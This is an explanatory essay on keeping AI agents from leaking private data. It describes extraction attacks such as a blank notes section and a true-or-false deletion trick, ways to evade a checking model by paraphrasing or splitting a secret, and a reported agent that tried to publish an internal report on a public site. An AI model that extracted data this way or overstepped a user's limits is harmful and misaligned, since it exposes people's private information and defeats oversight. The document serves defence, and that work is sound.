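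In one paper's running example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. An existing defence instructs the agent to check identity and consent whenever somebody requests information. Emily avoids this check by sharing a page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, where the agent writes the diagnosis. In another attack, Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the ones that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the statements that remain are the true ones. Neither attack used prompt injection. Despite the defence, the first extracted 52.2% of the protected items and the second 75.6%.

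FlowSeal keeps a register of protected records and their owners. Once the agent reads a protected record, the software treats everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly derived from it. If the agent then tries to write or send something to another person, the software intercepts the action and looks up the recipient. It allows recipients whom the data's owner has approved and blocks those on a list of untrusted ones. For everyone else, a separate model compares the text with the protected records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". The agent cannot skip this check, because it is built into the code and doesn't depend on the agent recognising a privacy question.

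FlowSeal reduced leakage to 0.5% for the first attack and 2.3% for the second. Across all attacks tested, leakage ranged from 0% to 3.3%. The agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the most permissive of five other defences.

Those harmless tasks required no protected information. In a separate test, the owner of the data was willing to consent, so sharing it was the right outcome. Only 32.7% of the items reached the recipient, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences, partly because the agent asked for consent less often. Failing to deliver so many items would be a serious problem for a hospital that has to send records to another hospital.

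FlowSeal also depends heavily on the separate model. When Shim and colleagues made that model answer "blocked" every time, leakage in the first attack was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When it always answered "safe", the agent completed 79.4% of them and leakage rose to 24.9%. The fixed rules ensure that a check takes place, but the check is a model's judgement about whether one text reveals another. The check is weakest against paraphrase, and Shim and colleagues warn that an attacker might also split a secret into several messages that each look harmless.

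### Planning what to disclose

PrivacyFlow, the system that Staab and colleagues built after their OpenClaw pilot, relies on judgement throughout. Before the agent acts, a planner rates how sensitive each piece of information is, notes where it came from and why, and estimates what each recipient could infer from it. For example, an agenda that mentions "remediation actions" may reveal a confidential audit to the manager under review. The planner then approves a plan, blocks it or consults the user, but the code does not force the agent to follow an approved plan.

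Staab and colleagues tested six models on 5,873 tasks, arranged in sequences of about six. PrivacyFlow cut the number of steps with a privacy failure by between 53% and 80%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of sequences without any failure rose from 52.9% to 75.1%. The average score for completing tasks fell only from 0.970 to 0.942 with that model, but from 0.902 to 0.716 with DeepSeek V3.2. Simply telling a model to protect privacy changed the share of steps without a failure by at most 3.2 percentage points, and lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers had added traps to the tasks, so agents should leak less in ordinary use.

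FlowSeal suits an organisation that can list its protected records and expects people to try to extract them. PrivacyFlow can identify unlisted details as sensitive, but when it misclassifies one, nothing stops the disclosure.

PrivacyFlow consulted the user at different rates depending on the model, from 3.1% of steps with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 89.4% with GPT-5.4. If every approved consultation counts as proper, GPT-5.4 handled 98.2% of sequences acceptably, up from 69.9%. But the user in these tests was another AI model, which accepted most proposals readily, as many real users do.

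### What a user's approval is worth

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes the high acceptance rate to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many requests stop reading them.

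As with other reviewers, a high acceptance rate alone does not prove inattention. An experiment that Anthropic published in August is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its alternative to permission requests was better. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

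Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task. Some of these users may just prefer a different approach, but they are evidently reading the plans. Asking users to approve a whole plan once may therefore protect people better than asking them to approve thirty separate steps.

People can deliberately choose to share their data without understanding who will be able to see it. In 2025, people who created a link to share a ChatGPT conversation could also tick a box to make it "discoverable". Smaller text explained that the conversation could then appear in web searches. In July, the magazine *Fast Company* reported that Google had indexed nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some about intimate matters such as users' mental health. Many people had apparently ticked the box without realising that strangers could find their conversations.

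OpenAI removed the option within days. Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, said that it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident, and that the company was working to get the conversations out of search results. OpenAI could have rewritten the small text instead, but removing the option also protected people who never read small text. The few who wanted their conversations to be public lost that option, which seems a small loss because they could still publish them elsewhere.

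### Models that check an agent's actions

Anthropic replaced many of Claude Code's permission requests with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. In August 2026 it made this "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so neither the agent nor text planted by an attacker can persuade it to approve an action. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. If the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. At Anthropic, an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site,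 and the checker blocked the attempt.

In the first published tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It might make the same error with "tell my team", treating permission to announce an absence as permission to explain the reason.

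In the August experiment, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It let 116 through, and the testers refused only six of those. Putting a tired user behind the checker would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person paying close attention might catch many more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

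Anthropic also has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the checker may never approve. Such an action could still get through if a model fails to recognise that it belongs in the category.

### Undoing and recording actions

Other safeguards make errors easier to repair. An agent can move emails to the trash instead of permanently deleting them, or hold an outgoing message for a few minutes. Claude Code is allowed to edit files within a project without a check because programmers can restore earlier versions. The "Nuclear option" in Yue's inbox was a command to trash emails. Gmail normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

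Nobody can undo a disclosure once the recipient has read it. If an AI agent tells a user's colleagues about the user's oncology appointment, deleting the message an hour later may only draw attention to it.

Logs help an organisation find out what an agent did, provided that somebody reads them. Users are unlikely to prompt an investigation, because leaks often occur during tasks that otherwise go well. The Binance hackers removed traces of their first intrusion, so logs should be stored where neither the agent nor anyone controlling it can alter them. Logs can also create a privacy problem. A full record of how an agent moved a medical appointment contains the medical details, so an employer has to decide which staff may read it.

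### One request, decision by decision

An employer that offers such an agent has to choose who or what makes each decision involved in the appointment request. The choice depends on whether someone can specify the right answer in advance, whether anyone can reverse an error, and whether somebody would notice the error in time.

If someone can specify the right decision in advance, software should enforce it as a hard limit. Otherwise a model can decide, as long as errors are easy to notice and reverse. If an error would be permanent or go unnoticed, a person should decide. That person should be the user when the decision mainly concerns the user's own life, and a named employee when it affects many people or needs expertise the user lacks.

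| Decision | Can someone specify it? | Can anyone reverse an error? | Would somebody notice? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which appointment the user means | Not always | Yes, before the clinic changes it | Yes, if the user sees the plan | A model, which asks if two appointments fit |
| Which new times to suggest | Only partly | Yes, before the user accepts one | Yes | A model |
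| When to give up the old slot | Yes, once the clinic has confirmed a new one | Often not | Yes, but too late | A hard limit |
| Whether a delay is medically safe | No | Not always | Perhaps not for months | A named clinician at the clinic |
| Who belongs to the team | Yes, from a list the user has checked | No, once they have read the message | Sometimes | A hard limit |
| What the team learns | Only for a minimal message | No | Seldom | A hard limit for the standard text, and the user for anything more |
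| Which accounts the agent can use, and who reads its logs | No | Partly | Seldom | A named employee of the employer |

The hard limit on the message could be a fixed text such as "I'm away on Thursday from 2 to 4", in which the agent fills in only the day and times. The calendar entry that colleagues can see would read "Busy". To tell the team more, the agent has to show the user the exact words and the list of recipients. The user would then normally approve one plan, containing the new time and the message, instead of approving each step separately.

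Under this arrangement, another patient may take the last free slot while the agent waits for the user to approve it. The user could avoid that by approving any weekday morning slot in the next fortnight in advance. Even with the fixed text, colleagues who see the same absence every Thursday for six weeks may guess that it is for treatment. No single message breaks a rule, so the agent would need something like PrivacyFlow's planner to notice the pattern and ask the user what to do.

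### Comparison with a protocol for whole jobs

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), researchers at the bank Santander's AI Lab, propose a more formal method in *When Not to Automate*. They assess whole jobs through five "gates". Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. They then score the job from 0 to 1 on each of four risks: losing unwritten knowledge, becoming less able to cope with failures, getting into trouble with regulators, and losing people's trust.

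A score of 0.70 or more fails the gate. If the first or second risk is too high, or the benefit too small, people keep the job. If the regulatory risk is too high, AI does the work under human supervision. If the risk to trust is too high, AI assists while a person decides. A job that passes every gate also needs a weighted average below 0.60 to avoid human supervision. A job that scored 0.65 on all four risks would pass each gate but still be supervised.

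An employer could use the protocol to decide whether an agent should replace the assistants who rearrange appointments. The table is based on the assumption that an agent is already in use, so it would not include what the organisation loses when those assistants leave.

But a job is too large a unit for deciding what an agent may disclose. The protocol's warning about excessive automation has the same problem. It appears when automated steps take up at least 80% of the minutes in a process, unless a regulator requires human involvement somewhere in it. Suppose the agent spends nine minutes finding and booking a new time, and the user spends one minute deciding what to tell the team. The process is 90% automated. Automating the user's decision as well raises the figure only to 100%, although that decision is the part most likely to hurt the user. The exception for human involvement is also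 too generous, because a legally required reviewer may still be ineffective.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the weights by consensus within the lab and applied them to stylised descriptions of jobs. They show that the method produces different results for different jobs, but they do not show that organisations make better decisions by following it. Nobody has tested the allocation in the table either, so an employer should try it on invented appointments before using it for real ones.

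### Regulation and responsibility for errors

Regulators have so far given organisations little guidance on agents. Reed and colleagues found in July 2026 that the ICO's AI guidance covered only systems from before generative AI, and that its work on autonomous systems had not gone beyond research papers and consultations. Olaizola Rosenblat argues in *After a $25 Billion Deception Ruling* (2026) that the US federal government should build its capacity to oversee products such as Meta's Muse agent before they do more harm to users' privacy.

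Reed and colleagues argue that an organisation should set technical limits on an agent's scope rather than rely on a policy of reviewing its decisions afterwards. The German fine against the clothing company H&M, which they cite as a precedent, is a weak one because it concerned notes that managers kept about their staff, not an autonomous system. Their advice is still sound, because a later review cannot undo a disclosure.

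Another proposal is to judge an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation. British law already sets a similar standard for self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A competent assistant would not tell a user's team about an oncology appointment, so an agent that did would fail. The standard works less well for errors that repeat, since an agent that misunderstands "tell my team" could embarrass thousands of users even if its average record is better than a person's.

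Under the GDPR, the *controller*, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, is responsible for what happens to it. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an agent is a decision about how to use data, so a controller cannot blame the agent's autonomy. The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence in the childcare benefits scandal, saying that no human had decided to discriminate, and the data protection regulator rejected it. The duty is less strict in practice, because regulators are often more lenient with organisations that followed their guidance. Reed and colleagues compare this to a standard of due diligence.

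If an employer supplies the agent and it reveals the oncology appointment, the employer would therefore normally be responsible for the error. The user's click on "approve" would be a poor defence if the screen did not show the message. Someone who uses a consumer agent for purely private matters is usually exempt from the GDPR, but the company that provides the agent is not.

The employer may know too little to prevent an agent's error. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, another company may have adapted the model for office use, and only the employer knows how staff use it. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the agent but extend some duties to its suppliers. Employers can start by requiring suppliers, in their contracts, to disclose problems and give access to data, as British financial firms already do when they outsource computing.

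Organisations may hesitate to monitor their agents for fear of creating evidence against themselves, just as this fear can keep their impact assessments bland. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating careful monitoring as a reason for leniency and a lack of logs as a failure in its own right.

The named employee must be able to see the logs and test results and to suspend the agent without waiting for a meeting. Binance lost time during the theft because it had to work out how to revoke access while the hackers were moving the money. An employer can practise by switching off the agent's access on a quiet afternoon, timing how long it takes, and checking that staff can still move an appointment by telephone.
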